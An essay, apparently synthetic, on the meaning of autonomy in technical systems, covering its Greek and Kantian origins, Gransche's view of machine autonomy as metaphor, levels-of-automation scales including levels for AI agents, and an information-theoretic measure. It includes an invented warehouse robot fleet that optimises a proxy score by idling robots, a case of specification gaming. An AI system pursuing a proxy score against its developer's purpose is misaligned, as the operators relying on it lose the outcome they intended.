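# What autonomy means in technical systems whose developers no longer fix their purpose

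## What the word autonomous means and why purposes are a problem

The word autonomy comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law or custom), and it first meant a city's freedom to live under its own laws. Immanuel Kant made it a property of persons in the late eighteenth century. Engineers, armies and car makers now use it for machines that work without a person directing each step. This use fits poorly with the older ones because a machine has a purpose. Its developer, the person or organisation that designs, trains and releases it, wants it to do a job, and that looks like the kind of outside rule an autonomous city was free of. Some systems also keep changing after release, by learning or by rewriting parts of themselves, and their purpose can then become unclear.

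### Cities, then persons

Perseus' dictionary entry for *αὐτονομία* gives "freedom to use one's own laws" and cites Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Full independence is probably too strong a reading. Gerolemou (2017), in *Thinking of Autonomy as Automatism*, reports the view of the historians Bickerman and Ostwald that *autonomia*, unlike *eleutheria* (freedom), concerned relations between states and mostly described a weaker state asserting itself against a stronger one. The term appeared in the years of the Delian League, the alliance through which Athens came to dominate its partners. In the historian Figueira's reading, Athenians recognised an autonomous ally by outward signs, such as that it supplied ships, kept its walls and paid no tribute. Hansen played down how much autonomy mattered to being a city-state, while Ma has reinstated its importance. *Empire,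 Autonomy and the Polis* discusses their disagreement.

The Greeks had a different word, *automatos*, for things that move by themselves. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus builds 20 three-legged tables that roll unaided to the assembly of the gods and home again. An engineer today would probably call the tables autonomous, although Hephaestus gave them their errand. Gerolemou sees the two Greek words as closer in meaning than most readers do, because she finds in Thucydides a kind of autonomy that works like an uncoerced habit.

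Greek writers occasionally called an individual autonomous. Sophocles' chorus applies the word to Antigone, who breaks the king's law to follow that of the gods. But according to *Normgiving Technology?* (Gransche, 2024), Kant gave the application to persons its lasting form. The political sense survived, and nineteenth-century jurists could still use "autonomy" to mean the power of certain bodies within a state to set legal norms. An ordinary citizen had no autonomy in that sense, because he could obey or break the law but not make it.

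Kant retained the political idea of being the author of one's own laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains this by analogy with a free state, whose citizens live only under laws that they made, say by voting or through representatives, whereas a colony on which another state imposes laws lacks autonomy. Similarly, a person is autonomous when the principles that bind her get their authority from her own will. Autonomy in this sense is self-legislation, so a life without rules would not qualify. Gransche notes that a person can find her rules in tradition or in the society around her rather than invent them, so long as she chooses them and acknowledges them as binding on herself.

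The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, being governed by rules that someone or something else has set. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, Kant found heteronomy in every attempt to ground obligation in the will of God, an objective order of values or human psychology, because each would put rational agents under an authority external to reason. No machine in use today obviously meets Kant's demanding standard for autonomy.

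### Automatic, automated, autonomous

When engineers call a system autonomous, they usually mean, as Gransche says, something like working without a user who monitors and interrupts. In *The age of machine autonomy?*, Bächle sets out a common way of dividing the field. An automatic system reacts to a simple threshold. An automated system follows detailed rules that people worked out in advance. An autonomous system finds patterns in unfamiliar data and can adapt to situations that nobody planned for step by step.

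One of the machines that Sifakis (2018) compares in *Autonomous Systems* is a thermostat. It switches the heater on when the room falls to a minimum temperature and off when the room reaches a maximum. Its readings need no interpretation, and it has nothing to plan. In Bächle's terms it is automatic. Sifakis calls it automated rather than autonomous, because a fixed controller serves a fixed set of goals.

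A driverless train shuttle has more to handle, including passengers and the position and speed of several cars. A controller written in advance keeps it safe, and the shuttle computes some commands as it runs to adapt to a changing load and keep the ride comfortable. It is a good example of an automated system, which carries out a process by rules fixed in advance without a person performing the steps. However, the commands it computes as it runs bring it close to being autonomous.

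A chess-playing robot has no controller written in advance. It reads the board through a camera, picks a strategy to suit the position and works towards a sub-goal that might lead to a win. Nobody wrote down the move it will make, but people did supply the rules of chess and the aim of winning.

Sifakis defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve coordinated goals by one's own means, without human intervention, while adapting to changes in the environment. This involves "goal management", which despite its name falls well short of self-legislation. In his design, the list of goals is part of the knowledge that engineers put in before the system runs, and the running system chooses from that list. A 2008 definition for unmanned vehicles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Gransche quotes with approval, is more explicit that human operators or another system assign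 the vehicle's goals. A 2002 paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory was less careful and distinguished autonomous systems from automatic ones by crediting the autonomous ones with free will.

Even careful definitions differ. Wiegerling and Radinković (2024), in *Technikphilosophie im Zeitalter „autonomer Technik“*, describe autonomous technology as technology that acts without further steering once data or a command has started it, and that ideally keeps learning. They count anti-lock brakes as autonomous at a very low level, whereas Bächle's division would more naturally class them as automatic. They also think it pointless to prescribe a better usage, since engineers have already adopted the word. Gransche gives a further reason not to try, which is that anyone who appeals to Kant to correct the engineers could be corrected in turn by an appeal to Herodotus.

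So "autonomous system" is best taken as a label for systems that choose among courses of action without step-by-step human direction. The label leaves open whether such a system is autonomous in any deeper sense. It may not be harmless, though. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, examines how applying the idea of autonomy to AI, particularly in defence, changes how people understand personal autonomy.

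### Technology as a whole

"Autonomous technology" can also refer to technology as a whole rather than a particular machine. Son, in the encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology*, associates this meaning mainly with Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner. Ellul argued in 1954 that *la technique*, all modern technologies taken together, develops by its own rules, and that political change and moral values no longer steer it. People now pursue efficiency instead of well-being, often without being clear about what efficiency means.

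Winner agreed in a 1977 book that nobody has firm control of the process. One technology creates a problem that another is needed to solve, as when nuclear power stations produce waste that has to be stored. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people change their ends to fit the means they already have. But he thought Ellul had left out human agency. In Winner's account, technology is only semiautonomous, because people let it drift by ignoring its politics.

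Historians of technology have objected that devices do not develop by an inner logic. The modern bicycle, for example, prevailed over a rival design with a large front wheel because people came to see bicycles more as transport than as sport. Son replies that the history of one device is irrelevant because Ellul's claim is about the system as a whole. But it is then hard to see what historical evidence could count against the claim.

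We cannot tell from the thesis whether a given machine is autonomous. A thermostat could belong to an autonomous technology in Ellul's sense without being autonomous itself, and a learning robot could depart from its developer's intentions in a society that controlled its technology very well. Reverse adaptation does apply to single machines, however, because a buyer can adjust what he wants from a machine to what it does.

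### The dilemma

If the developer's purpose determines what a system does, the system follows another's rules. However cleverly it chooses its means, it is then heteronomous, the opposite of autonomous in the older sense of the word. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI lacks genuine autonomy partly because it operates within the boundaries of objectives that people programmed into it.

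Learning does not obviously make a system autonomous. A navigation system might revise its criteria for choosing routes, but Gransche points out that it can do so only by the criteria of its learning procedure, which also came from outside. If the system could alter its learning procedure too, the same question would arise about the criteria it used to do that.

Gransche imagines a car that is autonomous in the full sense, so its developer's purpose does not determine what it does. It could reject the destination as well as choose the route. It might refuse to go to Munich today and prefer to rev its engine because it likes the vibration. Gransche calls such a system nonsensical and no longer useful.

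Uselessness may be the smaller problem. To say that a thing has failed or been misused, we need some idea of what it is for. A car that will not leave the garage has failed as transport, but if nobody can say what the car is for, nobody can say that it has failed, and an engineer would not know what to restore. Some theories of function make an artefact's purpose depend less on what its maker had in mind. This is also the side of the dilemma that frightens people. Wheeler observes in *Autonomy* that the most vivid expression of unease about autonomous AI is the vision of a superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge from those of humankind, though he suspects that a different class of AI systems is the more pressing concern.

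Whether autonomy poses a dilemma depends on what the developer "settles". A developer can fix the goal and leave the steps open, as with the chess robot, and an engineer who means only this by autonomy will see no dilemma. The harder cases come when the developer cannot build in the goal directly. She instead writes down an objective, a score or criterion meant to represent the system's purpose, and lets the system change itself to do better on it. If the objective doesn't match the purpose, the system can do better on the objective, exactly as she specified, and still not do what she wanted.

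### An invented warehouse

In an invented case, a developer delivers a fleet of robots to a warehouse to shorten delivery times. After release, the fleet can revise its own routing rules to improve a score that rewards availability, meaning that robots are charged and ready for a job. After a while, the fleet starts keeping robots idle near the chargers. No engineer wrote that rule, and the operator, the company that runs the warehouse and gives the fleet its tasks, did not ask for it.

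It is unclear whether the fleet is broken. It was supposed to shorten delivery times, and a robot parked beside a charger delivers nothing, but no part has failed and the revision procedure worked as designed. The answer also depends on whether deliveries actually slowed. Robots waiting with full batteries might help at the busiest hour, in which case parking them is a good method that nobody had thought of.

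Misuse seems a worse description, at least if the operator ran the fleet according to the manual. It fits better if the operator chose the score, or read a warning about it and carried on.

The remaining possibility is that the fleet's purpose is now to be available. It would be odd for a purpose to change because some routing rules did, without anyone deciding anything. It would be less odd if the operator noticed the idle robots, found them useful for urgent orders and began promising customers a robot at any moment. Winner's reverse adaptation would describe that case well, but it would be the operator who changed the purpose.

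It is no easier to say whether the fleet is autonomous. It makes rules for itself, in that it produced the new routing rules, but it was guided by a score it did not choose.

Four views of autonomy lead to different conclusions about cases like this. The first is that only a being able to accept or reject a law as its own is autonomous, so machine autonomy is a metaphor. The second is that autonomy means carrying out a task independently, which comes in degrees and does not depend on who set the task. The third is more demanding than the second and counts only systems whose goals are their own as autonomous, though it does not rule out artificial systems from the start. The fourth is that autonomy lies in the relations between machines, people and organisations, so no machine has it alone.

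They disagree about whether a system that changes after release keeps its developer's purpose, and whether "autonomous" can have a single meaning for road vehicles, weapons and factories.

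## The view that machine autonomy is a metaphor

Those who consider machine autonomy a metaphor, many of them German-speaking philosophers of technology, argue that a machine stays heteronomous however flexible it becomes. They accept that machines find routes, win at chess and learn from failures, but deny that any of this makes a machine the author of the rules it follows.

### The power to refuse

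Gransche argues that an autonomous person may follow most rules without thinking but can in principle reject any of them, including one imposed by her upbringing or her body. She can even accept a rule and still suspend it for herself on one occasion. He adapts this point from the jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Gransche thinks no robot could judge that a rule is valid for all robots, including itself, and then decide not to follow it on a particular occasion.

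This lets him admit that people often behave like machines. Someone who stops at every red light looks much like a self-driving car that does the same, but only the person could make an exception and refrains from doing so.

Gransche then lists what engineers mean by autonomy, including running without a continuous outside supply of energy, moving independently of people, selecting means to carry out an order, adapting that selection to the circumstances, and learning from past failures. In every case, somebody else gives the order and the machine cannot reject it. The car in his example, which would rather not drive to Munich, could reject an order, but nobody would have a use for such a car. So engineers have taken a word for choosing one's own ends and applied it to machines that select means to other people's ends.

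Gransche thinks that calling a machine autonomous because it selects among options, and therefore decides, explains one unclear word by another. A person solving a problem could always blink or hold her breath instead, but she does not count these as options because they are irrelevant to what she already wants. In his account, a machine does not prefer one state of the world to another, and people supply both its problem and the criteria for solving it. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have proposed counting goal-oriented behaviour as having goals. Gransche answers that the behaviour could just as well be oriented to a goal someone else assigned.

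He finds the missing element in the work of Christoph Hubig, another philosopher of technology. Hubig allows that a machine may represent rules, and possibly also itself as the bearer of those representations, but argues that it does not represent itself "as the subject of the recognition or rejection" of them. Greater flexibility does not change this part of the argument, because better sensors and more learning give a machine more ways to reach a goal without letting it decide whether to adopt that goal.

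The point about uselessness is weaker. A taxi driver can also refuse to go to Munich, but taxis are still useful because drivers usually agree. Gransche explains why no manufacturer would aim for a car with a will of its own, but he does not show that nobody could build one.

### "Is", "is not" and "is like"

If the word "autonomy" has moved from persons to machines, it matters how it moved. Gransche takes his account of metaphor from the French philosopher Paul Ricœur. Someone who says that nature is a temple uses "is" to convey both that nature is not literally a temple and that it is like one in some respects.

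The sentence "this robot is autonomous" can be read in the same way. The robot is autonomous in that it determines its own movements more than a twentieth-century car did. It is not autonomous, because it does not use reason to set norms. And it is like an autonomous person in that it alters its processes and some of its rules. All of this is true at once, so pointing out that robots differ from people does not refute the metaphor. The mistake is to hear only the "is", as Gransche thinks happens in debates about citizenship and personal rights for robots.

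He worries more about what the metaphor does to the idea of people than about how it inflates the idea of robots. If robots are like autonomous people, then autonomous people are like robots, and speakers may gradually come to think of human autonomy as rule-following and optimisation. He argues for this from the theory of metaphor, without evidence of how anyone's idea of autonomy has changed, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. His other practical worry is that calling a heteronomous machine autonomous draws attention away from who made the laws it applies to people, and by what right. This is easier to check in a given case.

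This view has a difficulty that Gransche partly sees himself. Kant also transferred the word, from cities to persons, since a person has no inner citizens for whom to legislate. If a word for cities could become standard for persons, it could presumably become standard for machines too. Shala (2014), in *Die Autonomie des Menschen und der Maschine*, notes that hardly anyone objects to saying that machines weave or bake, and that calculating machines have also entered everyday speech. Gransche accepts that people might narrow the meaning of autonomy until it fits robots literally. We would then need a new word for being a giver of norms.

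He also considers Hans Blumenberg's idea that some metaphors are "absolute" and resist translation into literal terms. Autonomy might be one of these, and might never have had a literal use. If so, calling machine autonomy only a metaphor is a weak criticism. The case against machine autonomy has to rest on the difference between receiving a goal and recognising one as binding, which does not depend on the word's history.

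### Purposes, strategies and means

In 2013 Germany's research ministry commissioned the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research to study how ideas of autonomy and control were changing as people worked with new machines. Gransche, Shala, Hubig and colleagues published the results in 2014, including a scheme that divides autonomy into three levels.

Normative autonomy is the freedom to choose, recognise, reject or set purposes. Strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose how to fulfil a purpose, and operational autonomy is the freedom to choose and use the means. An autopilot that follows a predefined route and coordinates the steering and braking has operational autonomy. If it can select the route, it also has strategic autonomy. It has no normative autonomy in either case, because it did not set the purpose of the journey or the standard for comparing routes.

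Gransche regards only normative autonomy as autonomy in the literal sense. He and his colleagues kept using the word "autonomy" for strategy and means so that they could go on talking to engineers, at the risk of some misunderstanding. Nearly everything on most of the numbered scales that engineers use to rank machines concerns strategy or means. A machine at the top of such a scale may handle a complex task in difficult surroundings without help, but it still hasn't chosen which task to do.

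The boundary between a strategy and a purpose is not always clear. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, imagine a social robot whose user keeps forgetting his door key. The robot records this in his profile and, without being told to, starts playing games with him to train his memory. They say that such a robot sets some of its own aims, always under human monitoring, and call this "technical semi-autonomy". In the three-level scheme the games would presumably be a strategy, since they serve the purpose of helping the user. But perhaps nobody had thought of memory training as part of that purpose. To keep the robot at the strategic level, one has to describe the purpose broadly enough to include whatever the robot does, and with a broad enough description almost anything will count as a strategy.

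### Describing machines without the word

The same philosophers have proposed ways to avoid being misled, one of which is to distinguish the capacities that the word "autonomy" covers. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Autonomie*, surveys definitions of technical autonomy and groups the quite different concrete capacities they describe. Some definitions concern doing without outside help, such as having one's own energy supply, moving without guidance or finishing a task without a user stepping in. Others concern the system's relation to its surroundings, such as carrying out the same order in different situations. The rest connect autonomy with a capacity to surprise us, through learning or through behaviour that nobody explicitly built in.

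A machine can have one of these capacities without the others. A robot arm bolted to the floor might learn a great deal but never move from its spot. Gottschalk-Mazouz therefore gives claims about technical autonomy a general form: *x* is autonomous in respects *a* under conditions *b*. A lawn mower might be autonomous in steering, but only inside a boundary wire and until its battery runs down. Speakers usually leave such conditions out. The formula also helps show that surprise depends on the observer, because a user may be surprised by something the designer expected.

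He also advises designers to build autonomous systems that can report whose order they are carrying out and why they are doing so in this way, and that let a person override them. The advice about orders would make little sense for a being that acted on its own authority.

Funk and Coeckelbergh draw a different distinction, between describing and evaluating. In robotics, "autonomous" describes how a device works, but when applied to people the word is normative and belongs with ideas such as freedom and responsibility. Moving from the first use to the second without further argument derives an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume warned against. The fact that a robot works unsupervised doesn't imply that we wrong it by switching it off, or that the robot rather than its maker should answer for damage.

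Funk and Coeckelbergh base this view on the work of Peter Janich, a German philosopher who started from everyday practice and language to clarify scientific terms. By their account, Janich argued that machines cannot in principle replace human communicative competence. People communicate within shared, intentional activity, much of it by gesture and tacit understanding, whereas a machine transmits information. Applying this to robots, they conclude that robots are tools within human practices, even if far more complex than a hand axe. But the step from communication to autonomy seems to need a further argument, since one could agree with Janich that machines do not communicate as people do and still wonder whether a machine could have ends of its own.

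Mathias Gutmann, a philosopher in Karlsruhe, has done related work. His *Autonome technische Systeme* (2009) treated autonomous systems as a subject for technology assessment. In *Robo- and Informationethics*, Decker and Gutmann (2012) ask whether expressions such as "autonomous systems" and "evolutionary robotics" properly describe the devices or are "mere metaphoric expressions". They want to settle this before taking up normative questions, such as whether a device could be an artificial person. They expect the answers to vary with the technique and with the perspective of whoever examines it, so they offer a method more than a general conclusion about machines.

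People also borrow in the other direction, describing the human body as a machine. ITAS's *New publication on robotics* (2016), a notice from Karlsruhe's institute for technology assessment, introduces a later volume that Gutmann edited with Michael Decker and Julia Knifka. Its contributors discuss the problems that arise when a single picture of everything as a machine obscures engineering practice. In evolutionary robotics, for example, "evolution" refers to a search that engineers set up and score, but the biological term makes it easy to forget their role.

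### A restricted sense of autonomy

Lenhard's *Autonomie und Automation* keeps self-legislation as one concept of autonomy and adds a more restricted one, closely tied to automation. Lenhard draws on the historian David Mindell, who finds that humans tightly control supposedly autonomous machines such as drones, and who regards full robot autonomy as a kind of myth. Mindell defines autonomy as a means, designed by people, of turning sensor data into purposeful plans and actions. Lenhard concludes that this sort of autonomy differs from automation only in degree.

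Gransche could agree so far, but Lenhard thinks that talk of autonomy in modern technology is not only metaphorical, because it describes something about the computer models inside that technology. His first example, from the philosopher of science Margaret Morrison, is much older than computers. The engineer Ludwig Prandtl built a water channel with a hand-cranked paddle wheel and watched fine shavings move in the current. What he saw led him to treat a thin layer at the edge as separate from the rest of the flow, which made the mathematics manageable. Nothing in the channel's construction had marked out that layer. Prandtl succeeded by letting the model guide him, as if it were an independent agent.

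Computers strengthen this independence. A scientist who wants to calculate a quantity such as the vapour pressure of a material writes down a theoretical model too complex to evaluate directly, so she simulates it. She compares the simulated value with a measured one and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the gap. A computer can repeat this process very many times. The final parameters reflect many different influences, which nobody can separate afterwards. Lenhard and his co-author Hans Hasse compare this to a rope, whose strength depends on how the strands interact.

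Machine learning takes the process further. In a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white trailer without braking. Tesla said the system had mistaken the trailer for a sign above the road. Lenhard traces the error to a neural network, in which an automatic procedure adjusts millions of parameters during training. He says humans cannot explain why the trailer resembled a sign in that network.

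None of this means that the car gives itself its own laws. Lenhard himself warns that being opaque and impossible to take apart is not sufficient for autonomy; the weather is opaque too. But he does show that a developer can supply every criterion and still be unable to trace why the system behaves as it does. If such a system is heteronomous, it is because its criteria came from the developer, not because anyone controls its behaviour.

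### Whether machines could ever be autonomous

Wiegerling gives the most uncompromising version of the view in *Technische Autonomie und das Problem der Widerständigkeit*. He thinks it is strictly false to call a technology autonomous as long as it serves as a tool. It would be autonomous only if it also refused its services, which would require ends of its own.

Wiegerling distinguishes this strong, Kantian autonomy from a weak kind, which consists in voluntarily following rules that others have set. He argues that although machines follow rules, they lack even weak autonomy because they do not follow them voluntarily. To follow a rule voluntarily, one has to understand it, be aware of oneself as following it, and be able to refrain from the action. A machine can try several methods on a problem but cannot judge the problem superfluous and drop it. A random generator would vary the machine's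 behavior without making it voluntary.

Wiegerling also applies Janich's criteria for action: responsibility for consequences, autonomy in setting ends, and rationality in choosing means. He grants machines only the last. He asks how anyone would hold a robot to account, and whether we would do it by unscrewing its gripper arm.

Refusal is harder to use as a test of autonomy than Wiegerling suggests. A lift that won't move when overloaded refuses a service, and so does a chatbot that declines a request. We would say both refusals follow a rule the developer built in or trained in. Refusal alone is therefore not enough, and Wiegerling needs his further claim that it must come from an end of the machine's own.

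He thinks this is impossible in principle. He argues that technical methods can capture types of things but never a singular event or the quality of an experience at a particular time and place. On his view, it must always be possible to run a computation on another machine, so no computation belongs to one individual as a person's experience does. He holds that autonomy also requires self-awareness over time, an ability to go beyond past experience, and a directedness towards what does not yet exist. His conclusion is only as secure as this substantial theory of consciousness. For instance, the fact that a copy of a process could run elsewhere doesn't obviously prevent the process from having ends.

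Gransche's position is less settled. Early on he writes of machines that "their being constructed means their heteronomy concerning their designers". Taken alone, this reasoning would also imply that no person is autonomous, because parents, teachers and genes form every child without the child having a say.

Wiegerling replies with Kant's idea that a human being is a citizen of two worlds, part of nature but also able to act on ideas such as justice. Gransche replies that influences on a person do not determine her, and that they often conflict, so doing what is socially proper can mean acting against a biological urge. But a machine can also have conflicting objectives and act on one over another. If Gransche says that the developer's weightings determined which one it acted on, a determinist will say that a person's upbringing and brain determine her choices in much the same way.

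Only the power to make an exception remains. It is odd for an account based on Kant to rest on this power, because in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* Kant says that people make exceptions for themselves when they violate a duty. Gransche probably needs only the weaker claim that a person who could have refused a rule makes it her own by following it. In a footnote he contrasts people who follow a rule because they fear the consequences of breaking it with a case in which "rejecting a rule is not an option by design".

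The argument then no longer depends on machines being built. If machines have no option to reject norms because of how they are designed, a different design might give them one, and being built does not in itself prevent a thing from recognising and rejecting norms. Gransche wavers on this. At one point he limits his claim to current systems and those under development, and sets aside as speculative whether machines might acquire an equivalent of reason or will. Elsewhere he says that autonomous systems can never have normative autonomy, or that fully autonomous ones are "highly unlikely or outright impossible". Funk and Coeckelbergh call total autonomy in a machine science fiction but not totally inconceivable. Gottschalk-Mazouz says only that machines cannot have personal, moral or political autonomy insofar as nobody recognises them as persons or as moral or political subjects.

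The view seems to combine a conceptual claim with a factual one. The conceptual claim, that pursuing assigned goals is not self-legislation, however cleverly it is done, is plausible and does not depend on the state of technology. The factual claim, that no present machine recognises or rejects goals as its own, is probably true but hard to confirm by watching machines, since a trained refusal or a random exception could look just like a real refusal. Gransche recommends probing any supposedly autonomous robot until the simulation shows, but does not say what result would count as passing. For now, the factual claim rests mainly on what we know about how people build machines. Only Wiegerling gives a developed argument that no future machine could be different.

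### The fleet and the rule for speaking

On this view the warehouse fleet is heteronomous, because it could not have rejected the developer's score as a poor guide to what a warehouse needs. In the three-level scheme, the fleet has operational autonomy when it steers and strategic autonomy when it revises its routing rules, both in the transferred sense. Changing its routing rules could not give it a purpose of its own, which it lacks. Any problem with the idle robots is a question for the developer who wrote the score and the operator who runs the fleet.

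Gransche doubts that people will give up the word "autonomous" for machines or reliably put it in quotation marks. A workable rule is to call a machine autonomous only when also stating in what respect, under what conditions, and whose goals it pursues. The warehouse manager could say that the fleet selects its routes and parking places without instructions from her staff, using a score the developer set. If she says only that the fleet is autonomous, a customer with a late parcel might conclude that nobody is responsible for the delay.

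## The view that autonomy is independence in a task, in degrees

An engineer can accept that no machine chooses its own purposes and still find the word "autonomous" useful. If she is comparing two pipe-inspection robots, she wants to know how much of the job each can do before a person has to step in. She can send both down the same pipe and count the interventions. This test does not require the robots to have a self or to recognise any law.

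The definition of vehicle autonomy that Gransche approves of comes from a glossary, NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008). Under this definition, people or another system assign the goals. A footnote in the glossary gives a dictionary's definition of autonomy as being self-governing, but the entry itself requires only the ability to sense, plan, decide and act to achieve the assigned goals. The developer's purpose therefore does not conflict with the machine's autonomy. The purpose sets the task, and the machine is autonomous to the extent that it completes the task without help.

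### A scale for underwater robots

In 1978 nobody could build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself, so engineers had to decide how much of the work to give to a computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation.

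In the version of the scale published by SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, the computer offers no help at level 1, and the human must do everything. At level 2 the computer suggests many ways to do the task. It narrows these to a few at level 3 and to one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always tells the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

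The computer does the same share of the work at levels 7 through 9, and only how much it tells the human changes, so even this simple scale combines two quantities.

According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted their levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system either was automated or was not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had not intended to provide any.

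A single number can't adequately describe the autonomy of most systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An air traffic control workstation might collect and display radar data with almost no human help while leaving every instruction to the controller. Its level would be high for acquiring information and low for choosing an action, and averaging the two would hide this difference.

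### Why a washing machine scores too well

The ALFUS framework, which came out of a series of workshops for American government agencies and their contractors, has three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) use a washing machine to explain why it has all three. A washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, so if autonomy were only the absence of human involvement, it would be more autonomous than a rover that crosses rough country and occasionally asks for help.

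Each axis has its own measurements. For human independence, an evaluator can divide the time operators spend intervening by the length of the mission, calculate the share of the plan that people made in advance, or record the level at which people give orders. An operator who assigns a whole mission leaves more to the machine than one who assigns a route or moves each joint. Measures of mission complexity include the number of subtasks, the precision they require and how much the machine must cooperate with others.

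The environment is the hardest to measure. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the number of choices open to a robot by the number that would serve its task. In the middle of a flat field every direction will do, so the ratio is 1. If only two of eight directions are useful, the ratio is 4, and if none is, it is infinite. But the ratio is 1 for both a railway and a tunnel through rubble, even though the tunnel is harder to get through, so they add a grade of difficulty. For example, a bridge only 5 per cent wider than the robot counts as highly restrictive.

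An evaluator can score each axis with a weighted average of its measurements, but these averages are sometimes misleading. A robot that plans well but can barely see will not manage a complex mission, so in such a case Huang and colleagues would use the lower score. They consider a single index for all three axes possible but probably too simple. They leave open whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as an unmanned vehicle when both work without human help. They also leave open whether a large vehicle ranks above a small one because it can cross wide ditches, or below it because it cannot use narrow bridges.

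These questions have no good answer if "level of autonomy" means a single quantity that every machine has to some degree. The workshop participants seem to have noticed this, because they renamed their central concept "contextual autonomous capability". They kept "level of autonomy" for the axis of human independence, and the other two axes describe the context. Several of the measurements still lacked a finished scale in 2007, and the axes overlap, so the framework is more convincing as a checklist than as a way to measure autonomy.

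### Five functions and a partial order

Sifakis identifies five functions that a machine would have to perform if no person were there to perform them, and his example is a soccer-playing robot. The robot has to interpret moving images (perception), keep a model of the field up to date (reflection), choose between attacking and defending (goal management) and work out how to do so (planning). It may also have to adjust its own behaviour, including how it chooses goals and plans, by learning or reasoning (self-adaptation).

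Sifakis counts an agent as autonomous if it performs at least one of these five functions. This is a weak requirement, since a camera that only recognised faces would presumably meet it. A system's level of autonomy depends on which functions the machine performs and which people still perform for it, and a fully autonomous system performs all five. He fits the SAE levels for cars into this scheme.

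This gives only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. Suppose two delivery robots have identical goals. If both perceive and plan for themselves but only one adapts, that one is more autonomous. If one only perceives and the other only plans, neither is more autonomous. Sifakis restricts the comparison to agents with identical goals, so the question about the ant does not arise.

He also ties autonomy to the functions a system performs rather than the techniques it uses. He considers machine learning essential but says it meets only a small part of what an autonomous system needs. One therefore cannot tell how autonomous a product is just from knowing that it uses AI.

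### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that acts in an environment such as a computer desktop. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far its design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user.

They illustrate the levels with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At level 2 she is a *collaborator*, who divides up a shared plan with the agent and can take over its part at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and she is a *consultant*, who can pause it and ask for changes but may be unable to take over.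 At level 4 she is an *approver*, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs her approval for something consequential. At level 5 she is an *observer*, who can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

The model, the tools and the computer stay the same throughout. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and does not simply grow with capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has considerable autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision.

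In their definition, though, a user can be another AI agent. A level 1 agent might take every instruction from a program, with no person involved. A low level therefore guarantees human oversight only if the user is human.

They propose that an outside body should issue "autonomy certificates" stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate. An evaluator would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reached a chosen threshold, it would be at level 5. If not, the evaluator would repeat the test with more and more user involvement until the agent reached the threshold, and the kind of help it needed would determine its level.

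This test does not quite fit the definition, which is meant to keep autonomy separate from capability. Harder tasks or a higher threshold could move an agent from level 5 to level 3 without any change to its design, so the result depends partly on capability. A change to the agent's model, tools or surroundings can also invalidate its certificate, so a system that rewrote its own rules every night might need a new certificate each day.

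*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nevertheless adopts the five roles to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) instead derives five levels, numbered 0 to 4, from four dimensions of authority, and relates each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

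*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, sets out both the user roles and a scale that names its levels after the AI's role. The two are easy to confuse because both use the term "consultant". An AI "consultant" is at level 2 and contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas an agent whose user is the "consultant" is at level 3 and runs the project. Customers would learn very little from an advertisement for a "level 3" agent that didn't specify the scale.

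### Independence without a task

Every scale so far needs a task before anyone can apply it. In 2008 Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost proposed a measure of autonomy that does not. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) also discusses it, in a simple form that compares a system's state at one moment with its state at the next. Call the present state of the system S, its next state S′, and the present state of its environment E. The measure is

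I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S′ | E) is the uncertainty about the system's next state for someone who knows the state of the environment. H(S′ | S, E) is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the system's present state. The difference is the information that the system's present state adds about its next state, beyond what the state of the environment already provides.

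The simplest cases are machines that store a single bit. In the table, the machine's present bit and the environment's bit are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| What the machine does | Uncertainty, knowing the environment | Uncertainty, knowing the machine's state too | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the environment's bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
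| Keeps its own bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps its own bit, but flips it by mistake one time in four | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
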